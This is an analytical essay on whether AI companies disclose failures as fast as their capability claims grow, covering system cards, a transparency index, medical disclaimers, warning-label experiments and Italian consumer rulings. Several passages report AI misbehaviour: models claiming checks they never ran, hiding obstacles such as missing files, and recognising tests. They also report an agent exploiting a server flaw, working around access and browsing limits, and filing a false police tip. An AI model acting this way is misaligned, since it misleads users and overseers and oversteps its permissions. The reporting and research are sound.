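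OpenAI's post illustrated this with two of the company's small models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model is far better by the Model Spec's ranking.

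Futurism goes too far in saying that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had not trained its models to admit when they don't know an answer, since the newer model often declined to answer. But a year later, in Artificial Analysis's test, Astra still gave wrong answers to about half of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Users therefore often don't get the warning that would help them most, that the model doesn't know the answer.

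OpenAI tests a related kind of honesty in the Astra card. In one test, it gave the model a question that required a web search, disabled the search tool, and checked whether the model's final message disclosed that the tool wasn't working. Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra. In a second test, on programming tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol made false statements about its work four times as often as Astra, for instance by reporting checks it had not carried out. OpenAI ran both tests without the standing instructions that its products use to prevent this behaviour, so it should be less common in ChatGPT than in the tests.

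### An agent that leaves things out

The trend then reversed in one respect with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which more often failed to report obstacles such as a missing file. OpenAI listed this among the opening highlights of the November system card. It added in the launch post that new instructions in Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

OpenAI openly disclosed the problem in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), in a section with the unflattering title "Blocker Deception". But its launch post promises "Professional outputs that match industry standards", and most professions would expect a person to mention that she never received one of the files.

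This failure is worse for users than its modest description suggests, because the advice under the text box to double-check answers doesn't help much with it. A user can check a statement by looking it up, but she can't easily check for an omission without redoing the work. The Model Spec classifies deliberately withholding information that would change the user's understanding as a form of lying. It is unclear whether "deliberately" applies to a model that leaves something out, but the user is equally uninformed either way.

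The true rate may also differ from the measured one. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being tested. For this reason, Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time. If a model is more forthcoming when it suspects a test, it will leave out more in ordinary use than it did in OpenAI's tests.

### Warnings to investors, and rules for advertisers

Companies that sell shares to the public must also describe their risks to investors. In its annual report for 2024, Microsoft, which sells Copilot, warned that AI algorithms and training methods may be flawed, that the data behind them may be insufficient or biased, and that its products might not work as intended. Investors can sue over a risk that a company failed to mention, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. Users can't learn from such a list which risks are likely or when to check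 the output.

No AI company or industry body appears to have published a rule for wording capability claims, but the advertising industry's self-regulators have begun to apply general advertising rules to AI. In the United States, the National Advertising Division, which companies fund to settle disputes about advertisements, reviewed Microsoft's claims for Copilot in 2025. Microsoft had advertised that up to 75% of users said Copilot made them more productive. The division decided that the survey showed how productive users felt and was not good evidence that they had got more done. It recommended that Microsoft drop or change the claim. Microsoft disagreed but said it would comply. Earlier that year, the division had objected to Apple's use of "available now" to advertise AI features, some of which were not yet available.

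Such rulings cover one advertisement at a time, after it has appeared, and only if someone investigates it. They also concern claims with a definite meaning, and it is less clear how the division would rule on "Welcome to the AGI era".

Anthropic's constitution for Claude may be the strictest published standard for this kind of language. It prohibits Claude from creating false impressions, including through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. The rule applies to what Claude tells users, not to what companies write about their products. If it applied to advertising, an advertiser who wrote that a system "can" prepare a tax return would have to say how often it gets one right.

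## Has disclosure kept pace with capability claims?

In August 2025 OpenAI promised an expert in any subject, and 13 months later it promised an agent that could do anything on a computer. Disclosure would have kept pace if users could still find out, as easily as before, how far the product fell short of its description. A company could publish fewer warnings and still meet that standard if its model improved until it nearly matched its description. Most of the evidence consists of counts of warnings or documents, which can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with the gap between claim and product.

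### Medical disclaimers from 2022 to 2025

The steepest recorded fall in disclosure is in medicine. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested 17 language models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions. The questions came from what people type into search engines and symptom checkers, and covered symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. The study also tested models that can read images on 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?"

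GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, included a medical disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers to the written questions. The average was 12.4% for models released in 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

The reported 1.05% rate of disclaimers on medical images looks like a mistake. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 gave none, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only for skin pictures, 3.1% of the time. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them for 26.9% of mammograms, 26.0% of skin pictures and 68.8% of chest X-rays, up from 54.1% of chest X-rays for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The four models' rates average about 10%, so disclaimers fell by roughly half rather than nearly disappearing.

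The results for written questions are more reliable, but the yearly averages make the decline in disclaimers look more gradual than it was. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, and the other eight models from 2024 must have averaged only about 1%. So most companies' models had nearly stopped giving disclaimers a year before the average reached its lowest point.

Sharma and colleagues counted as disclaimers only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and not advice to consult a physician. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) used a broader definition and got nearly the opposite result. The researchers took 227 descriptions of undiagnosed symptoms that patients had sent to doctors online and gave them to GPT-4o,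 Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% included advice to see a medical professional, and fewer than 1% had neither a referral nor a disclaimer.

Grok 3 never gave a disclaimer in the first study, but in the second, 89% of its answers told the patient plainly or urgently to see a doctor. Some of the difference must come from the questions, because somebody with an unexplained pain needs a doctor more often than somebody asking what a test result means. The models also gave more urgent advice to see a doctor when the symptoms were more urgent, which a fixed notice under a text box can't do.

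However, a patient can learn from a referral that her symptoms need attention, but not whether the chatbot's explanation of them is reliable, since even a confident specialist might refer her. The narrower count is therefore more relevant to whether people overrate these systems.

Among the models that read images, disclaimers became rarer as diagnostic accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.64), although newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. One could defend this decline by saying that better models need fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues reply that even a highly accurate model can't replace professional advice, and they want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. But accuracy surely affects how strong the warning should be, since a patient has more reason to doubt a model that misreads one X-ray in three than one that misreads one in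 a hundred.

The old disclaimers were also mostly missing from the answers most likely to do harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about the safety of medicines, where a mistake can be fatal. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* reports a similar problem in a newer model. Across ten invented eye cases, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers that carried a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that could have caused harm. When disclaimers disappeared, users lost a regular reminder that they were talking to software, but the disclaimers had not reliably shown them which answers to doubt.

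Sharma and colleagues accessed the models through programming interfaces, so their count leaves out the notices that the chat apps always display. No count appears to cover the models of late 2026.

### One hundred indicators

Researchers at Stanford and other universities scored 13 developers of foundation models on how much they disclose (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Foundation models are the large general models on which companies build products such as chatbots. A company earns one point for each of 100 indicators it meets, such as disclosing how it tested the model before release. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct the scores or clarify what they had disclosed, which raised scores by nearly ten points on average.

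The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports the latest result. The table shows six companies whose scores fell between 2024 and 2025.

| Company | Change in score | Who prepared the 2025 information |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | The company |
| Anthropic | −5 | The researchers |
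| Google | −6 | The company |
| OpenAI | −14 | The company |
| Meta | −29 | The company |
| Mistral | −37 | The researchers |

The fall in the average is an imperfect measure of how disclosure changed, mainly because the researchers changed most of the indicators. Of the 100 indicators, nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were revised. Some became harder to satisfy. For example, in 2024 a company earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same material in both years could have lost the point.

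The companies assessed also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were added in 2025, and five companies from the 2024 edition were missing. The four newcomers averaged 21.5 and the other nine about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the drop in the overall average from 58.

Third, the researchers changed how they collected information. In 2024 every company prepared its own report, in which it could disclose information it had not published before. In 2025 Mistral and Anthropic didn't submit reports, so the researchers searched for public information with help from an AI agent. This may explain part of Mistral's fall, but Anthropic lost only five points in the same situation. OpenAI and Meta prepared reports in both years, so their falls must have other causes.

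Rankings within a year are better evidence because all the companies face the same questions. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and took the last two places in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), though a harder questionnaire might have put some of them off. In a few cases, the researchers identified a definite step backwards. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

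Even a perfectly consistent index of this kind would only partly answer the question about users, because 34 of the 100 indicators concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, computing power and water. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of those 34 points. This information is worth having for other reasons, but a tenant asking a chatbot about her lease doesn't need it.

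Four indicators concern capabilities: whether a company discloses which abilities it trained for, publishes test results when it releases the model, provides the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat the tests, and measures how far the test questions overlap with the training data. No company adequately disclosed the overlap. This matters for capability claims because a model can score well on questions it has already seen, as Astra may have done on old software flaws.

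Earlier editions had a separate group of indicators for limitations. In 2025 Wan and colleagues merged it into a group of five on risks, which cover what risks the developer considered, how it tested for them and whether outsiders also tested for them. A company could apparently earn all five points with a thorough account of weapons and misuse, without listing any everyday tasks that its model does badly.

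Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored far better than those that sell to the public. IBM scored 95, the Index's highest score to date, while xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest, 14. Business customers may demand documents before signing a contract, which ordinary users can't do. The 2025 edition covers flagship models as of May 2025, which for OpenAI meant o3, the predecessor of GPT-5. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December, so the Index doesn't yet cover Astra.

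### Late and missing system cards

In 2025 several companies released models without first publishing the documents that describe their risks and failures. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. The clearest case of a very large claim preceding disclosure was Grok 4. Elon Musk introduced it in July as better than PhD level on academic questions in every subject, and xAI published its model card about six weeks later.

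Few ordinary users read system cards, but journalists and researchers do, and much of the coverage of a model appears in the first few days after its release. A card published six weeks later is too late to affect that coverage. OpenAI's reason for not publishing a card for GPT-4.1 suggests that the company sees cards mainly as a way to report new dangers. But a model that poses no new danger can still give more wrong answers than the best model, and people with free accounts often get the weaker one.

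OpenAI did better with Astra. The company was much more candid in the system card than in the launch post, and it expanded and corrected the card during September.

AI agents need their own safety documents because their failures depend not only on the underlying model but also on what software they can use and when they stop to ask permission. In the 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, Leon Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents. The developers of 25 had disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no published information about tests by outsiders. Only four had a system card written for the agent itself. Many of the developers build on other companies' models, which may have their own cards, but a buyer can't assume that a model's card covers the agent.

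### What specialists can now read

Disclosure about catastrophic risks has grown a great deal. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A few months later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the agents they use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

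The documents have also become longer. Anthropic's system card grew from about 40 pages for Claude 3 in 2024 to about 120 for Claude 4 in 2025. Its August 2026 risk report, a separate document, has 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). Length is a crude measure, because facts can be harder to find in a longer document. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a section on weaknesses in its own analysis, where the company acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

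The report covers three dangers: models acting against people's intentions in high-stakes settings, AI automating AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It does not cover false answers to ordinary questions. That is reasonable for a report on catastrophes, but users learn almost nothing from its 186 pages about whether to check an answer.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the first of the three dangers. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were too limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read an internal version, and examples missing from the public one made them think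 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An expert who read only the public version could therefore have formed too favourable a view. However, Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, and did neither.

Anthropic was less open about METR's next assessment, which concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It gave METR extensive unpublished data but then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a legitimate worry, and METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, including one unwelcome to Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's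 Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but adds that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have to take more of this on trust than they did with the October review.

### A false tip to the police

Some recent disclosures are much easier for an ordinary user to follow. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its browsing tool.

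Anthropic set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, 2026). The police marked the tip as spam. Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days later (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

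Anthropic's openness about these incidents counts against the charge that companies hide their products' failures. It had already published two reports, on 30 July and 9 September, about more serious incidents, and said it was trying to publish such accounts more often, without waiting for the next system card. It judged the effects of the incidents in the October report to be minimal, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

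But the incidents happened in Anthropic's own tests and internal work, and the company described them as examples. A user about to let Claude fill in forms can learn from the report what might go wrong. She would also need to know how often such problems occur in the product she is using to decide how closely to supervise it.

### The figure that went missing

OpenAI does publish some rates of this kind, disclosing its systems' failures in absolute numbers. It has reported how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks, and Astra's system card shows how often the model made unauthorised transactions or leaked data in difficult tests.

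However, OpenAI disclosed less about Astra's factual errors than it had about GPT-5's. The GPT-5 card estimated how many typical ChatGPT answers contained a major factual error, but Astra's card, published 13 months later, gave no such estimate.

Astra almost certainly makes fewer factual errors than GPT-5 did, so its users may need the figure less, but they can't tell how much less without seeing it. This is one measure at one company, and OpenAI may have had a good reason for changing the test. Still, most people would probably ask for this figure first, and OpenAI stopped publishing it as its claims grew broader.

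Specialists know much more about what AI systems do wrong than they did in 2023, particularly about misuse and loss of control. Ordinary users have gained much less, because the most informative disclosures are in long documents written for other people. These documents also cover catastrophic risks in more detail than wrong answers about leases or medicines.

### What a direct measure would need

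Nobody appears to have measured whether disclosure keeps pace with capability claims, partly because outsiders can't easily check those claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies' statements about safety are hard to confirm or refute because they follow no common format. Their claims about capability also lack a common format and are hard to check for the same reason.

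Researchers could start by listing what the company and its leaders told the public the product could do at each major launch since GPT-4. For each claim, they would then look for the figure that someone who believed it would most need. If a company says its agent can draft a tax return, that figure is the share of returns the agent gets right. The researchers would record whether the company had published the figure by the day it made the claim, and whether the figure applied to the version most people use.

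The score for a launch would be the share of claims with such a figure. Suppose a company makes 10 claims in one year and publishes figures for 4 of them, then makes 30 the next year and publishes figures for 9. Its disclosures more than double, but its score falls from 40% to 30%. A company could also fairly raise its score by claiming less.

The researchers should calculate the score twice, once counting figures from any public document and once counting only those that appear where people see the claim, such as the launch post or the product. For Astra, the first score would probably be much higher, because OpenAI put several of its failure rates only in the system card. The researchers would also have to score old and new launches by the same rules to avoid the problem that Wan and colleagues created by rewriting their indicators.

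Published figures may also make a product look better than it is, so independent testers would need to check it. Their tests would also show which missing figures matter most. Users lose much more when a company leaves out a success rate of 60% than when it leaves out one of 99%.

Vague claims such as "we are now in the AGI era" are harder to score because no figure corresponds to them. If researchers left them out, a company could improve its score by replacing specific promises with grand ones, but counting every one as undisclosed could let a single enthusiastic speech cancel the credit for a careful system card.

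## Do warnings correct users' expectations?

Publishing a failure rate or a warning helps users only if it changes what they do. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that her lease allows a dog. A notice under the text box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes protects her only if she sees it and understands that a "mistake" could be a clause that doesn't exist. She also has to suspect this answer and read the lease correctly.

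A warning can fail at any of these steps, and experiments often can't show which. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for advice and other tasks. Nearly all measured whether people relied on the AI's output, but few measured whether people had doubted it, or had tried to check it and missed the error.

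Current notices are weakest at the third step because they give the tenant no more reason to doubt the answer about the dog than an answer about the rent.

### One hundred answers

A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether a warning identifies the doubtful answers. A chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and anyone who checks a wrong answer discovers the error. One version of the chatbot carries a general warning, which doesn't show users which answers to check. Another marks 20 answers as doubtful, including eight of the 10 wrong ones, so users who check only those 20 find eight errors.

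| What the user does | Checks | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the general warning | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Obeys it and checks everything | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Checks 20 answers at random | 20 | 2 on average | 8 |
| Checks the 20 marked answers | 20 | 8 | 2 |

With the signal, a user finds four times as many errors in the same 20 checks. Two of the 80 unmarked answers are still wrong, so an unmarked answer is right 97.5% of the time. That is accurate enough for a pub quiz, but a user who must be 99% sure of a medicine's dose would need to check the unmarked answers too.

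A poor signal can be worse than none. A user who checks half of all answers at random will find about five of the ten errors. If she instead checks only the marked answers, she will find eight with this signal. With a signal that marked only three of the errors, she would find three and probably feel safer than before.

### General warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested ChatGPT's own warning in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. They gave 186 medical students three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other. Students who saw the warning with this feedback switched in 15.9% of cases, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

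The title overstates this result a little. The students gave the advice only about half the weight that people gave advisers in earlier research, so there was little trust for a warning to reduce. The trial also had too few students to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. Because the cases were ambiguous, we can't say that the students who ignored the advice did better.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a more encouraging result. Their 400 participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated quantities such as the number of chickpeas in a picture. They could then change their answers after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was good only half the time. One group saw a sentence beginning "Remember to verify this information" with each piece of advice. On the LSAT questions, this group was significantly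 better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice than people who didn't see the sentence.

The warning was the same every time, so it can't have shown participants which advice was bad. Presumably it made them read more carefully. But it did not help on the estimates, and even on the LSAT questions it didn't significantly raise the share of right answers. Each participant saw it only a few times, in a session of about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, because people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

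A more specific warning may not be enough either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real dispute from their lives with a chatbot that had been instructed to treat whatever the user had done as justified. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Two other banners warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and one added that this had been shown to harm relationships. Both lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, but neither significantly changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

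Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may give "a false sense of protection". Their evidence for a gap between what people think of the chatbot and how it influences them is weaker than the paper's title implies. The strongest banner lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.09, nearly the same amount, although only the first effect was statistically significant. The evidence on making amends is stronger, since the banner increased people's willingness to do so by 0.09 standard deviations at most. All these effects are small, and users may find flattery about a quarrel harder to resist than a wrong date, which they can look up.

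### Doubt in the answer itself

A chatbot can put the warning in its answer, for example by beginning with "I'm not sure". People respond strongly to such phrases. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accepted an answer instead of looking it up. They accepted it 92% of the time when it began "I'm completely sure it's", 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and never when it began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's".

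Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested expressions of doubt with 404 people, who answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any sources they liked. Most had help from an AI search engine that was right on half the questions. For some participants, it began half its answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
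| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Impersonal wording such as "There is uncertainty" had a weaker effect, too small to distinguish from chance in this comparison.

The researchers added the expressions of doubt at random, so they contained no information about which answers were wrong. The doubt still helped because the AI was wrong so often that almost any reason to look elsewhere was useful. In the group that saw first-person doubt, when the AI's answer was wrong, people answered correctly 52.0% of the time if it expressed doubt and 43.6% if it didn't. When the AI's answer was right, doubt lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%.

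If those rates held for a chatbot that gets 90 of 100 answers right, expressing doubt about every answer would keep users from accepting about 0.8 of the 10 wrong answers, but would lead them to reject about 2.7 of the 90 right ones. The two effects would balance for a chatbot that is right about 74% of the time. These figures are rough, but they suggest that hedging every answer could do more harm than good as a chatbot improves. Users may also avoid such a chatbot, since people who saw doubt expressed in the first person were less keen to use the system again.

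Expressions of doubt are more useful when they accompany the answers a model is likely to get wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how far models are from doing this. For GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, they estimated the model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, or to its own answer being true. Some of their 301 participants then read the model's normal explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

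Imagine picking one right and one wrong answer at random. The model's confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, but readers' confidence was higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely errors that was missing from their explanations. (The imaginary signal in the example above would score about 83%, counting ties as half.)

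On the multiple-choice questions, readers were also too confident overall. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a problem for companies whose chatbots explain nearly everything at length.

The researchers then had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and compared explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence with the normal explanations. With the matching explanations, readers' confidence was closer to the answers' actual accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But Steyvers and colleagues selected the matching cases afterwards, so nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. People who used one might come to trust its expressions of doubt more, or get tired of them.

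Matching the wording also didn't help people answer the questions. When they chose a different answer from the model's on the multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They were relying on their own knowledge of subjects they mostly hadn't studied. A tenant who learns that an answer about her lease is doubtful has a better option, because she can read the lease.

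### Links that few people open

Chatbots can make their answers easier to check by linking to their sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people obscure factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answers. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the chatbot.

| What came with the answer | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
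|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources made people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations made them more likely to accept both. The last row is probably closest to everyday use, since chatbots normally explain their answers, and in that condition people still accepted more than three quarters of the wrong answers.

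Participants opened a source only about a quarter of the time. Some said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so links could lead people to trust an answer that its sources contradict. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so people would probably catch more errors on subjects they know.

### Two weeks of flags

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but people see the real notices for years. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) followed 45 frequent users of ChatGPT and Claude for two weeks. A browser extension had another AI model, normally from a different company, check each exchange for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. In the first week, the extension recorded the findings without showing them to users. In the second, it placed a coloured flag under each suspect answer, which users could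 click to see the reason.

The extension flagged about 44% of answers in the second week. Nearly all the users said it had made them more aware of possible harms. Users' average rating of how often chatbots are correct fell from 4.07 to 3.87 out of five, but their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed.

Users' behaviour didn't change much either. After a flagged answer, they asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot 10.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% in the week when they couldn't see the flags. The difference was not statistically significant. If people in the invented example checked only one flagged answer in ten, they would find, on average, fewer than one of the 10 errors, so the accuracy of the flags would hardly matter.

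Users may have checked more than the logs show, because the logs did not record visits to other websites. Ignoring many of the flags may also have been reasonable, since more than 90% were for minor concerns and users found about a third of the flags they rated to be unhelpful. But Elangovan and colleagues paid users a bonus of up to $40 for rating flags, which must have made them more attentive than they would have been at home.

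Some users relied on the extension to catch errors. One felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". Users also reported doing each of the survey's five kinds of checking less often while the flags were visible, although only one decrease was statistically significant. The study had no comparison group, so we can't be sure the flags caused the decreases. As in the example, the danger is that a careful user stops checking unmarked answers.

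### Who does the checking?

"Check important info" is sensible advice, but it makes users responsible for checking, and perhaps to blame if they don't. A few of Kim's participants suspected that the system's expressions of doubt were also meant to shift blame. One thought it expressed doubt "to absolve it of responsibility" if it turned out to be wrong.

A warning doesn't necessarily remove a company's responsibility. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. They argue that organizations shouldn't assume that people who have been warned will check an answer.

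### After an inflated claim

None of the studies discussed here gave people an inflated claim about a chatbot and then a warning, so there is no direct evidence that these measures can offset such a claim. Todkar (2026) came closest in *The Transparency Trap*, combining disclaimers with persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend" in short passages of advice. Neither the phrases nor the disclaimer's position significantly affected how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But the study had only 52 participants, and they reported nearly as much influence from the disclaimer when there wasn't one, so their answers can't have measured the disclaimer's influence. A few participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the information more.

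A general notice may not be enough to correct users' expectations. The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" doesn't contradict the description "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything", because experts make mistakes too. A user who believes both will expect the mistakes to be rare and to occur on hard questions. The notice also comes late, after the user has decided to ask the chatbot instead of a doctor, and first impressions may persist even after some use of the product.

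Doubt that matches the model's confidence could still help at that point, because it concerns the answer in front of her. A description of where the system fails could also help. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, describing the kinds of cases an AI system tends to get wrong helped people catch its errors in three areas. Such a description would directly contradict "anything", and users could read it before deciding what to ask.

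## What does the law require companies to say?

In 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, investigated three chatbot companies for not warning users clearly about hallucinations, the false information that chatbots make up. The companies were DeepSeek of China, Mistral of France, and ScaleUp of Turkey, whose app Nova AI gives access to several other companies' chatbots. These cases are the closest precedent on whether companies must give such warnings. All three promised to improve their warnings, and the authority closed the cases without deciding whether any of them had broken the law.

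### The warning in English

AGCOM's *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a resolution by Italy's communications regulator, quotes the authority's main complaint about DeepSeek. The authority considered the notice under the chat box, "AI-generated, for reference only", too generic to tell an average consumer that an answer might be invented. The notice also appeared only in English, even when the conversation was in Italian. DeepSeek did admit in its terms of use that answers might contain errors, but the terms were also in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the home page to find them.

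Under Italy's Consumer Code, which follows EU law, a company can mislead people by leaving out information they need for a commercial decision. The Italian authority treated choosing DeepSeek over a rival as such a decision. In the Nova AI case, it cited Italian court rulings that the code protects people even when a service is free, according to *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati.

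The authority also thought the missing information could affect what people did with the answers. It considered this especially serious because people can ask a chatbot about almost anything, including health, money and law. By this reasoning, a company that promises an expert in any subject has more need to warn users than one that sells a recipe finder.

According to the Italian Competition Authority's (2025) decision, DeepSeek replied that no company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations, only to reduce them, and that its existing notices were enough. The first argument is a poor answer to the charge of not mentioning a fault, because users have more need to know about a fault that nobody can fix, though it might help a company accused of selling a badly made product. The authority accepted that hallucinations can't be eliminated at present, but still wanted a clearer warning.

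Mistral made a better argument, that everyone already knows AI systems hallucinate. If so, a warning would tell them nothing new. Mistral also pointed to a help page on the subject and to the terms it showed people when they first used its chatbot, Le Chat, according to the Italian Competition Authority (2026). But the fact that AI systems hallucinate is hardly common knowledge. Only about half of the Americans in the Searchlight survey knew what "hallucination" means in AI, though some of the others may have known that AI systems make things up without knowing the term, and Italians may be better informed.

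### What the companies promised

DeepSeek agreed to put a permanent notice in Italian under the chat box, which translates as "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies." It also promised a similar notice on the sign-up page and another inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It agreed to translate its terms into Italian and try to reduce hallucinations, but set no target. Mistral's new notice translates as "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers." ScaleUp agreed to explain that Nova AI only passes on other chatbots' answers.

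The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced the three outcomes on 30 April 2026. It imposed no fines, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations*. The promises bind only the companies that made them, but GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, thinks the DeepSeek decision clearly shows other companies what the authority expects.

The law requires fairly little. The authority called the new notices effective because of their wording, language, visibility and links to the terms. But the wording is almost the same as the line under ChatGPT's text box, and general warnings like this have had weak effects in experiments. The extra notice on sensitive subjects at least appears where a mistake could do the most harm.

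The authority also didn't have to consider exaggerated claims, because DeepSeek said it had run no advertising campaigns in Italy. The cases therefore don't settle how much more a company must tell people after calling its product an expert.

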